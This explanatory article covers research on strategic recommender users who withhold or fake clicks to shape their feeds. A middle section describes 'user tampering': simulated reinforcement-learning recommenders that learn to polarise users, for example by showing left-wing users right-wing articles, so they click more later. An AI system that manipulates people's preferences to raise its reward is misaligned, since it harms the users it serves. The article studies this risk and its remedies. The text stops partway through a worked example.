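# Strategic users who anticipate and counteract recommender influence

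## How recommenders learn from behaviour, and what a strategic user is

A recommender system is software that picks what a person sees next on a service such as TikTok, Netflix or Spotify, and learns what to pick from her responses to earlier picks. Many users know roughly how this works, and some adjust their behaviour accordingly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe an Instagram user who comes across a cat video she would enjoy. She scrolls past it because she expects that watching it will fill her feed with cats, and she would rather have a mixed feed.

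The recommender records a skip. Taken at face value, the skip means that she doesn't like cat videos, but she does. Economists and computer scientists call people like her strategic users and have built game-theoretic models of their behaviour. They want to know how common this behaviour is and whether it gets people the feeds they want. A harder question is whether looking ahead makes users any safer from recommenders that would profit from changing what people like.

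### The feedback loop and its signals

The recommender (or platform) shows the user an item, she decides whether and how to engage with it, and the recommender uses her response to help choose the next item. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) cites a 2015 count in which recommendations accounted for 80 percent of the hours streamed on Netflix.

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's tastes from the behaviour of users who resemble her. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) starts from a version in which the software gives every user and item a position in an abstract space and scores each pair by how well their positions match. The user's new responses shift her position, which changes the items that score well for her.

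Theorists often use simpler models. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), the platform has a short list of possible user types, assigns each a probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule after every response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two types: cat enthusiasts, who watch 90 percent of the cat videos they are shown, and general viewers, who watch 30 percent. If the platform starts at even odds, the probability that the user is an enthusiast rises to 75 percent after one watched cat video, or falls to 12.5 percent after one skipped. One response can therefore matter a lot when the platform has little other data, as in the cold start, the early phase in which a recommender shows a new user varied items to learn her tastes. Haupt and colleagues confine all of the user's strategic choices to this phase, which they acknowledge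 is a simplification because real systems keep learning.

The observable responses that a recommender learns from are called engagement. Explicit signals, such as ratings or presses of the "not interested" button, are those a person gives to state a preference. Implicit signals are by-products of using the service, such as clicks, skips, and dwell time (how long a person stays on an item). The distinction is a bit loose. Haupt and colleagues count a like as explicit, as do most people who study strategic users. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, classifies likes as implicit.

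Explicit signals are fairly clear, but they take effort and few people give them. Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can infer a person's interests from her behaviour, lists several meanings that a skip can have: momentary disinterest, fatigue with a kind of content, or a video that doesn't suit what she is doing at the time. Someone who skips a few cooking videos may still love cooking. The cat video adds another possibility, that the user intends the skip as a message. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", meaning ordinary behaviour that a person performs because she expects the platform to draw conclusions from it.

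Services weigh these signals differently, so the best way to avoid cats depends on the service. According to *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, TikTok's feed starts out from implicit signals such as watch time, whereas other social media services begin by having new users choose whom to follow or befriend. Scrolling past cats quickly therefore makes sense on TikTok, although TikTok (2023) also lists "not interested" responses among the things that adjust a feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that when Twitter (now X) first published its ranking formula, the formula appeared to make no use of predicted dwell time and gave a high weight to the predicted chance of a "not interested" response. A Twitter user of that period could have lingered over cat posts with little effect on her feed, provided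 she sometimes marked them "not interested".

### Naive and strategic users

A naive (or myopic) user does what pays best at this moment and ignores its effect on later recommendations. A strategic user chooses her present behaviour partly for that effect. Cen and colleagues make this precise in their 2024 paper. Let $Z_t$ be the item that the platform recommends at step $t$, let $B_t$ be the user's behaviour in response (say, "watch for five seconds and press like"), and let $U(B_t, Z_t)$ be what she gets out of it. The naive user solves a fresh problem at every step, while the strategic user picks one policy $\pi$, a rule for responding to whatever comes up, for all $T$ steps together:

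$$\text{naive:}\ \max_{B}\, U(B, Z_t) \qquad\qquad \text{strategic:}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

In the second expression, later items depend on her earlier behaviour through the algorithm she believes the platform runs. The platform's actual algorithm does not affect her choice. When $T = 1$, there are no later items to influence, so the two users behave the same way.

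Recommendation algorithms typically rest on the exogeneity assumption that a user's response depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. The naive user satisfies this assumption because she doesn't consider the algorithm when she decides what to do. The cat viewer violates it, because her response to the same video changes with her beliefs about the algorithm, even when her tastes stay the same. If she thinks it tracks dwell time, she scrolls past or cuts the video short. If she thinks it tracks only likes and comments, she watches to the end but doesn't like or comment. If she thinks the feed is random, she has no reason to hold back. A platform that assumes exogeneity would infer a different taste from her behaviour in each case.

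People can also mislead a recommender unintentionally, by spending the most time on items that they value less on reflection. Researchers call this inconsistent preferences. It is a separate problem from strategic behaviour because it can arise however the algorithm uses what people do, and even if they have never thought about the algorithm.

Boutilier and colleagues use "strategic" more narrowly, only for actions that anticipate what other agents will do. In their view, a listener who picks a so-so track to get more from the same artist is just planning around a machine that behaves predictably. They would be more willing to call her strategic if she believed that the recommender was promoting certain content regardless of her interests, and acted to prevent it. They also expect most users to pick whatever they like best most of the time, an expectation that surveys and experiments can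 test. The broader usage is more common in this literature, and it has the advantage that researchers can apply it without knowing what users think of the platform's motives.

Strategic users adjust what they reveal in order to get a better feed, unlike creators who game rankings by changing what they post to win an audience. They also want a long run of recommendations that suit them, whereas a loan applicant who games a classifier typically wants one favourable decision, whether or not she merits it.

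### Looking ahead and moving first

Models of these users take their terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A reward is the quantity a decision-maker tries to maximize. The viewer's reward might be enjoyment and the recommender's might be minutes watched, and a recommendation that increases one may not increase the other.

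A discount factor, written $g$ here, is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later step: a reward two steps away counts for $g^2$ of its value now. The effective horizon, $1/(1-g)$, is roughly how many steps ahead the decision-maker looks. Some more invented numbers show what this does to the cat video. Say that watching it is worth 1 and skipping it is worth 0. Afterwards, a mixed feed is worth 0.8 per video and a feed full of cats 0.5. Skipping costs her 1 now and gains her 0.3 on every later video, for a discounted total of

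$$0.3\,(g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.3\,g}{1-g}.$$

That exceeds 1 once $g$ passes about 0.77, an effective horizon of a little over four videos. A viewer with $g = 0.5$, who looks about two videos ahead, watches the cat, while a viewer with the same tastes but $g = 0.9$, who looks about ten ahead, scrolls on.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) gives both the user and the recommender a discount factor. A recommender that optimises only for immediate viewing time shows whatever it predicts will hold the viewer longest, while one with a long horizon may show something she will watch for less time if it can learn more about her from the response.

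Some theorists leave out discounting. In a 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, the strategic user maximises the payoff she ends up with in the long run. They argue that people think about how a platform will use their data without much regard for when. This assumption matters because waiting a few months to learn from a click could discourage strategic behaviour in users who discount, but wouldn't affect users who care only about the eventual payoff. It's hard to say which assumption is more realistic, and it probably varies. Someone who skips a cat post to fix this evening's feed, for example, is surely discounting.

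In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. For example, a platform might commit to recommending more cat videos to anyone who watches three to the end, and a viewer who knows this rule stops at two. The platform also moves first in the model of Haupt and colleagues, where it commits to a rule that maps what a user consumes during the cold start to what she gets afterwards, and in the 2023 model of Cen and colleagues. In Shirali's model, the users move first. They commit to habits of engagement, such as opening only one celebrity clip in ten, and the algorithm, which has plenty of data from which to infer those habits, responds as well as it can.

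Both arrangements are idealised. When the platform leads, users need to know its rule, but most have only a folk theory, an informal account of how the algorithm works. Platforms sometimes publish more. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the source code of its feed in January 2026, after Elon Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, but few people will read it. When users lead, they need to keep to a habit long enough for the platform to detect it, which is a lot to ask of someone browsing casually.

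In an equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose a recommender adds only one extra cat video for each one watched, and a viewer who knows this watches the cat videos she enjoys. They are in equilibrium if neither could do better given what the other is doing. In a Stackelberg game, the leader also takes the follower's reaction into account when it commits to a strategy. Haupt and colleagues compare that case with one in which the platform assumes users are naive when it designs its rule, but the real users see the rule and plan around it. The cat viewer at the start is in the second situation, and her skip misleads the platform because it treats the skip as a naive user's.

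### Three aims behind the same behaviour

Scrolling past the cat could serve quite different purposes, and a log of her behaviour would not reveal which.

She may be skipping the cat video to help the recommender learn her tastes, because she likes variety and expects the software to overreact to one video. One participant quoted by Cen and colleagues in the 2024 paper gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song that he or she hated, hoping to hear more punk, and explained that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". The thumbs-up was false, but the listener meant it to give the recommender a more accurate picture of his or her tastes.

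Or she may be hiding a taste, so that the recommender's picture of her stays incomplete. She might prefer to keep her interest in cats off this platform, or fear advertisements for cat food. One respondent to a survey by Haupt and colleagues followed no hiking accounts, so "tiktok doesn't know i have an interest in it". In practice hiding overlaps with helping, because people often conceal an interest to get a better feed.

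A strategic user's remaining aim is to keep her tastes from changing. She may suspect that a month of cat videos would leave her wanting little else, and skip the first one to prevent that. Clear examples of this aim are harder to find. A few of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, some for privacy and some to avoid addiction by keeping the platform from learning their preferences too well. Avoiding addiction is a similar aim, but a person can worry about how long she spends on an app without worrying that it will change what she likes. Boutilier and colleagues imagine another similar case, a user who tries to stop a recommender from promoting content against her interests. She is trying to protect her feed, which protects her tastes only indirectly.

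Most models and experiments study helping and hiding rather than resistance. The models leave out resistance because they hold the user's tastes fixed, so she has no change to resist. Haupt and colleagues give each user a fixed type, Cen and colleagues fix her payoffs in advance in their 2023 model, and Shirali holds her interests constant throughout a session. Other researchers, including Agarwal and Brown in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, let past consumption affect later choices. To study resistance, a model needs both tastes that can change and a user who anticipates the change and cares about it.

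The question about manipulation depends on this last aim. The worry is user tampering, in which a recommender raises its later reward by changing the user's preferences instead of serving the ones she has. Being good at the other two aims may not protect her much. She can carefully train her feed to match what she likes each month without noticing that the feed is changing her tastes.

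## Why a recommender can gain by changing a passive user

Suppose the cat viewer watches the video after all, and each cat video makes her a little fonder of cats. If people who are very fond of cats also watch more videos, this change in her taste will lead her to watch more later. A recommender optimized only for her next click gains nothing from that, but one optimized for a year of clicks may gain by showing her cat videos that she barely likes now.

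The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry in 2019 about recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, defined user tampering formally and simulated it. The passive user in their argument is in effect a naive user whose tastes can change. Her clicks and changes of taste follow a fixed rule.

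### Reading an incentive from a diagram

The formal definition uses causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem. A square node marks a decision, a diamond marks the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximise, and a circle marks anything else that matters. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows a causal effect, while an arrow into a square shows information the decision-maker has when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time gets a new node at each step.

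*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to read a system's incentives from such a diagram. In one of its examples, a recommender chooses posts (a square) to maximise clicks (a diamond), using a model of the user's original opinions. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, since people click on posts that suit them. Another runs from the posts to the user's influenced opinions (a circle), and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks.

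The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions if influencing them is a means to more clicks. To test for this, suppose that the recommender shows its best choice of posts, but that her opinions shift as if she had seen some other posts, $d$. Let $U$ be the clicks, $X$ her influenced opinions, $U_{X_d}$ the clicks in this imaginary case, and $o$ what the recommender observes. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

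$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,].$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through $X$, to the utility. Her influenced opinions lie on such a chain. The recommender might also do better if her original opinions were different, but they aren't on such a chain because no arrow leads to them from the posts. A diagram without a chain rules out the incentive whatever numbers are attached to it, but a diagram that allows the incentive doesn't show how strong it is.

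### The path through a user's interests

Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram repeats a few nodes at every time step $x$. The circle $S_x$ is the record of recent recommendations and clicks. The recommender uses this record to choose a recommendation, the square $A_x$. The record and the recommendation lead to the next record, $S_{x+1}$. The reward, the diamond $R_x$, depends on both records because the difference between them shows whether the user clicked the recommendation.

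A diagram with only these nodes leaves out the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics, even though their records are identical.

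They therefore add a circle, $\theta_x$, for the interests that the record misses. An arrow runs from $\theta_x$ to $S_{x+1}$, because interests affect clicks, and another runs from $A_x$ to $\theta_{x+1}$, because what people read can change what interests them. These arrows open a new path to reward:

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

The article shown today changes the user's interests, which affect whether she clicks on the next one. Each click earns the recommender a reward. The designers want it to earn clicks by showing her things she already likes, which is the shorter path $A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$, but a click earns the same reward on either path.

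Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing $\theta$. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation than the same training would have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. This second definition is broad enough to cover a music service that gradually taught someone to love jazz, since it applies whether or not the user would welcome the change.

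Closing the path is difficult. If designers kept every trace of the user's interests out of the record, it could not contain her clicks, and the recommender would have nothing to learn from. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, so that it gains no reward by changing the real user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on her own would keep seeing very little of it.

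*Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that the suggestion would fail with a model trained on ordinary click data, because the model would absorb the effects of past recommendations on people's opinions. The recommender's policy would then again depend on how users change. The paper also warns that conclusions drawn from these diagrams are reliable only if the rules behind the circles don't respond to other rules in the system, and it lists an early version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's analysis among those this puts in doubt. A passive user meets this condition, but if a user clicked differently whenever she thought the algorithm had changed, the diagram would need a square for her decisions.

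### A simulation with political news

The diagram shows that tampering is possible in principle. To find out whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on each source. The five users in the training population start with the following probabilities.

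| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These probabilities change only when a left-wing or right-wing user gets a recommendation from the opposing side. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing recommendation, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The reverse happens for right-wing users, and the centrist never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probability at 0.75 so that nobody clicks on everything. They based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, and they acknowledge that the rule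 greatly simplifies that research.

The recommender's only information is how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. Its reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click on the last article is worth about 97 percent of a click on the first. It uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and revises the estimates as results come in. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version of Q-learning over the neural-network version common in recent research on recommenders because the simple one provably converges on the best policy.

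They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist articles that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with four new users who were not in the training data.

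A recommender can get more clicks in total from the strong-left user by showing her right-wing articles first. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each right-wing article multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1. If the recommender shows her 30 left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but her probability of clicking on a left-wing article rises to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18. A recommender that maximized only the probability of the next click would never start this way, because she is initially four times as likely to click on a left-wing article as on a right-wing one.

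The measured gain is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans plot the accumulated rewards but give no single figure for the advantage. They compared the trained recommender with one that chose at random throughout and with a crude baseline that chose at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The baseline earned nearly as much reward as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because the algorithm still kept converging on the tampering policy over several rounds of retraining. But about three of the baseline's ten random recommendations come from the opposing source, and each of these accidentally polarises the user too. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the trained recommender's reward came from changing people.

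These results come from a simulation whose users were programmed to polarise. They show that a standard learning algorithm can find a way to gain by changing its users without being instructed to look for one. They provide no evidence that real users change in this way, or that a commercial system with millions of items would find the same opportunity. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the environment as "highly abstracted" and call for tests with more sources, longer sessions and users whose interests also change for outside reasons.

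### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting user tampering can be set out like this:

1. The recommender maximises engagement over a long horizon.
2. A user's engagement depends on her preferences.
3. What the recommender shows her changes her preferences.
4. Some preferences produce more engagement than others, by enough to repay the cost of moving her towards them.
5. The user responds by a fixed rule. She does not foresee the change and cannot act against it.
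6. The recommender's learning method finds the most rewarding policy available.

Therefore the recommender will learn to change her preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans build premises 1 to 5 into their simulation and test premise 6. Premise 1 is at least plausible for real platforms, since Kasirzadeh and Evans report that companies such as Facebook had already begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical claims that will be true for some people and some kinds of content but not for others.

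Premise 5 matters most because the estimates of loss and gain in premise 4 depend on it. The strong-left user puts up with a run of articles she dislikes, then clicks more on left-wing ones, and never strategically withholds clicks. She has no defence, because a right-wing recommendation polarises her whether or not she clicks on it. A user who looked ahead would contradict premise 5 and might undermine premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 would still hold, and premise 6 would be harder to assess.

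### Other incentive results with passive users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with a more elaborate model of the user in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They placed preferences on a circle and started users at around 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly near 80 degrees, and even less randomly near 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. When a recommender picked items at random, users drifted mostly towards 80 degrees. A recommender with a long horizon drove them strongly towards 270, and a myopic one did so less strongly.

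Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
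| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing content they would have got nothing out of before their preferences changed. The myopic recommender also changed people's preferences, though it had no incentive to, so a change in preferences is not by itself evidence of tampering. The penalty largely solved the problem in this setting but reduced engagement somewhat. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that.

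Their users look ahead to some extent. They expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and their tastes drift towards what they expect to see, because such tastes are easier to satisfy. But they never use this expectation to influence the feed. Their clicks follow a fixed formula, in which the chance of choosing an item rises with how common it is in the feed and how well it matches their current preferences. For premise 5, it matters whether users use their expectations to influence the feed, not just whether they have them.

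*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) generalises the problem to any AI system whose actions can change what people want. It compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and finds that each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The framework extends the Markov decision process, a standard model with a single decision-maker, so here too the person whose preferences change does not choose any actions.

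### Recent work that keeps or drops the passive user

Passive users are still common in recent models, many of which treat recommendation as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) model people whose opinions respond to their neighbours, their inner beliefs, their views on related topics and the recommendations. These opinions follow a fixed equation, and users do not decide whether to click.

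A version with one user and one topic shows how the incentive arises. Let $x$ be her opinion, with 0 as the point where it would settle without recommendations, and let $u$ be the stance of the content she sees. At each moment the platform tries to keep down the cost

$$-e\,xu + q\,x^2 + r\,u^2,$$

where $e$ is the weight on engagement, $q$ penalises extreme opinions and $r$ penalises pushing content too hard. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is $u = ex/2r$, which leaves a cost of $(q - e^2/4r)\,x^2$. If $e^2$ is less than $4qr$, extreme opinions are costly to the platform. If it is greater, they are profitable. With $q = r = 1$, the switch comes when the weight on engagement passes 2.

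Mariano and Frasca prove a condition of the same form for whole networks and show that, when it fails, the platform's best policy can make opinions grow without limit. Sometimes no best policy exists. Real opinions can't grow forever, so the result is better read as a warning about the direction in which such a platform would push them. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), a longer analysis from later that year, keeps the same model of users, adds a penalty for recommending content far from the user's current view, and classifies the ways the design can go wrong.

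*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which content that matches people's current opinions drives them towards extremes, while some randomness in what they see weakens the drift. Users are slightly less passive in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), where how long they watch depends on their opinion and determines how much the content changes it. A person could in principle protect themselves by choosing to watch less, but users in this model don't choose, because their watching time follows from their opinion.

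In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) do let the user defend herself. Unlike the strategic users in Haupt et al. and Cen et al., their "reactive" user has opinions that can change. A recommendation affects her opinion directly only if she clicks on it. When she doesn't click, her opinion moves back towards its starting point, though her neighbours still influence it. Each time she finds that her opinion has drifted beyond a set tolerance, she cuts her probability of clicking by a fixed factor.

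They prove that if constant clicking would push a reactive user past her tolerance, her probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run, and the recommender's direct influence ends. Consider a user without neighbours whose starting opinion is 0 and whose platform always recommends content at 1. With illustrative weights of 0.4 on her starting opinion, 0.3 on her current one and 0.3 on the content, constant clicking would take her opinion to about 0.43, but if that is past her tolerance and she is reactive, her opinion returns to 0.

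To protect her opinion this way, she has to give up the content. In the same example, with each click worth 1 to her, the reactive policy is better in the long run only if she puts less than 30 percent of the weight on enjoying content and the rest on keeping her opinion. If she has neighbours, the protection is also incomplete, because they keep clicking and pass the recommender's influence on to her.

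This user contradicts premise 5's claim that she cannot act against the change, but not its claim about foresight, since she notices a drift after it has happened and then follows a rule of her own. The recommender in the proofs is also limited, because it shows everyone the same content forever. A recommender with a long horizon might learn to keep her drift just within her tolerance so that she keeps clicking.

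## Users who plan ahead: what they gain, and how their data mislead the platform

The reactive user in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model cuts back on clicking only after her opinions have drifted, whereas a strategic user works out in advance what the platform will infer from her clicks. In the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, the strategic user wants a better feed and, because her tastes are fixed, doesn't need to guard against drift. She can often get a better feed, and the platform often earns more too. But her clicks give the platform a false picture of her, which can lead it to make mistakes when it changes its algorithm.

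### How the game runs

The platform moves first. It commits to a finite list of user types, or user models, each of which predicts how likely a user is to give each response to each item. It also commits to an algorithm that chooses a feed based on the probabilities it currently assigns to those models. The user knows the models and the algorithm, and chooses a strategy that sets how likely she is to click on, skip or otherwise respond to each item. In each round, both receive a payoff, and the platform uses her response to update its probabilities.

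After many rounds, the probability usually collects on the model nearest to her behaviour. The distance between her strategy $q$ and a model $\hat q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\hat q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(B\mid Z)}{\hat q(B\mid Z)}\right],$$

where $Z$ is the recommended item, $B$ is her response, and the average runs over the items the platform actually shows. The distance is zero when the model predicts her perfectly, and it grows as her behaviour becomes more surprising under the model. The nearest model may still be a long way off. If nothing on the list fits her, the platform settles on whichever model fits least badly.

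The best-fitting model can depend on what is in the feed, and the feed depends on which model the platform currently favours, so sometimes the platform never settles. For these cases Cen and colleagues borrow a method from Frick, Iijima and Ishii. They cross out any model that another one beats whatever the platform's current probabilities are, and repeat this with the remaining models until no more drop out. The user plans for the worst of the survivors. Her problem is then

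$$\max_{q}\ \min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(Z,B)-\lambda\, d(q,q^{\text{naive}})\,\big],$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the probabilities that the platform could end up with, $U$ is her payoff from each item, and $d$ measures how far her behaviour departs from a naive user's. The number $\lambda$ is the price of that departure in effort.

### An example with eight films

Cen and colleagues illustrate the model with a film service. Here is a small version with invented numbers. The service has four horror films (category A) and four comedies (category B). It can recommend the same film any number of times, so each one stands for a narrow kind of film. The user likes three of the horror films and one of the comedies. She gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes, loses 1 by clicking on one she doesn't, and gets nothing if she ignores the recommendation. The platform gains 1 from any click.

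The platform has three user models. The "horror only" user clicks on 99 percent of horror films and never on a comedy. The "comedy only" user does the reverse, and the "everything" user clicks on 99 percent of all films. The platform recommends films in proportion to their predicted chance of a click, apart from a tiny share of random recommendations for exploration.

Suppose she clicks honestly, on all four films she likes. Her first click on the comedy rules out "horror only", under which that click was impossible, and her first click on a horror film rules out "comedy only". Only "everything" remains, although she ignores half the films. The platform therefore shows her all eight films equally often, and she clicks 0.5 times per round on average.

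Now suppose she ignores the comedy she likes. The "horror only" model predicts that she will ignore every comedy, while the "everything" model gives her a 1 percent chance of ignoring each one, so every comedy she ignores multiplies the odds in favour of "horror only" by 100. The platform soon settles on that model and fills her feed with horror films. She likes three-quarters of them, so she now clicks 0.75 times per round. She loses only the comedy, which made up an eighth of the feed she got by clicking honestly.

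Ignoring comedy lowers her payoff by almost nothing in the long run, because the feed hardly ever offers her any. Exploration lowers it slightly more. If a share $e$ of the recommendations is random, her payoff is $0.75-0.375e$, which is still higher than the payoff from honest clicking as long as $e$ is below two-thirds.

With other tastes she would have no reason to hold back. If she liked only horror films, honest clicking would already bring her a horror feed. If she liked two horror films and two comedies, she would get 0.5 either way. Cen and colleagues prove that, with little exploration, planning ahead benefits her when the films she likes fall in both categories but make up a larger share of one than of the other.

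### When the platform gains too

The platform's payoff also rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and in this set-up it cannot fall. An honest user clicks only on films she likes, so her payoff equals her number of clicks. A strategic user's payoff can't exceed her number of clicks, because each click adds at most 1 to it. If planning raises her payoff, she must therefore click at least as often as before.

Cen and colleagues prove a broader version of this result for users and platforms whose payoffs are similar enough, and they describe the user's planning as a form of coordination. The user knows which films she likes and steers a crude algorithm to the best feed it can produce. In this model, the platform infers her tastes from her own behaviour. If it also compared her with other users, what it inferred from her click would depend on their behaviour too.

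The platform's gain disappears if its payoff diverges enough from the user's. Suppose advertisers pay the platform four times as much for a click on a comedy as for a click on a horror film. If a horror click is worth 1, the platform earns 0.875 per round from a naive user, who clicks honestly, and 0.75 from the strategic user, whose feed is all horror. The strategic user likes her feed as much as before, but the platform would prefer a naive user.

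### Predicting the effect of a new algorithm

The platform now has a record of someone who never clicks on comedies. The record does no harm while the algorithm stays the same, since it correctly predicts what she will do. But companies also use such records to decide whether to change the algorithm.

Cen and colleagues consider a platform that wants to show less toxic content. In their proof, the user also likes a second comedy. Suppose a tenth of the recommendations are random, and the platform's models predict clicks on 75 percent of films in a matching category. She still does best by clicking only on horror. The toxic films are the three horror films she likes and the two comedies she doesn't, and the new algorithm cuts their weight to a hundredth of what it was.

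| Clicks per recommendation | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's prediction | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Strategic user, if she kept her old strategy | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Strategic user, with her new best strategy | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Naive user with the same tastes | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The platform predicts a small loss because the filter moves a few recommendations from horror to comedy, and the platform expects no clicks on comedies. But the filter removes nearly all the horror films she likes and leaves the two comedies she likes. She therefore switches to clicking only on comedies, and the platform settles on "comedy only" and fills her feed with those two. A company that trusted its prediction would reject the filter, even though it would have made both the company and the user better off.

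Some of this error comes from crude models. The platform has one click rate for all horror films, so it can't tell that the filter hits the ones she clicks on. Cen and colleagues therefore prove a second result in which the platform's list contains a close match for every possible pattern of behaviour. Even then, for any algorithm, there is another one as similar to it as you like, and a user whose response to the change the platform gets badly wrong. The error is at least

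$$\sqrt{\zeta^2-4(\beta-\alpha)}$$

minus an amount that can be as small as you like. Here $\zeta$ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs that the platform could predict under the new algorithm, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper limits on the variance of its payoff. If that variance is about the same whatever the user does, the error can be nearly as large as $\zeta$.

A tiny change can have such a large effect because a strategic user may be almost indifferent between two very different strategies. In the proof, the user's payoff is $(V-c)^2$, where $V$ is the platform's payoff and $c$ is a constant, so she wants the platform to do either very well or very badly. With the right $c$, she values the two outcomes almost equally, and the slightest change in the algorithm makes her switch strategies. It's hard to imagine a real viewer with these tastes. It's easier to imagine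 someone who is nearly indifferent between using an app for news and using it for music, and who sticks to one so that the feed stays coherent.

Naive users don't cause this problem. The platform can predict their responses as accurately as it likes by making the same list of models finer, as long as its algorithm doesn't react too sharply to small changes in its estimates.

### How a better list of models can backfire

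Cen and colleagues show that adding models to the list can lower the platform's payoff when the user is strategic. They assume that it never does so for a user whose behaviour stays fixed.

In the original film service, with its 99 percent click rates, one user likes two of the horror films and one comedy. She gets 0.375 clicks per round (3 in 8 rounds) if she clicks honestly, and 0.5 per round if she ignores the comedy. The platform then adds a fourth model, "half of everything", which predicts a 50 percent chance of a click on any film.

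The new model, "half of everything", suits a picky viewer. Suppose the platform shows her each of the eight films once, and she clicks on only two of the four horror films. Each of those clicks, and each decision to skip a comedy, is about twice as likely under "horror only", and together they favour that model by a factor of about 63. But each decision to skip a horror film is 50 times as likely under "half of everything", and the two together favour the new model by a factor of 2,500. The platform therefore settles on the new model and shows her everything equally often.

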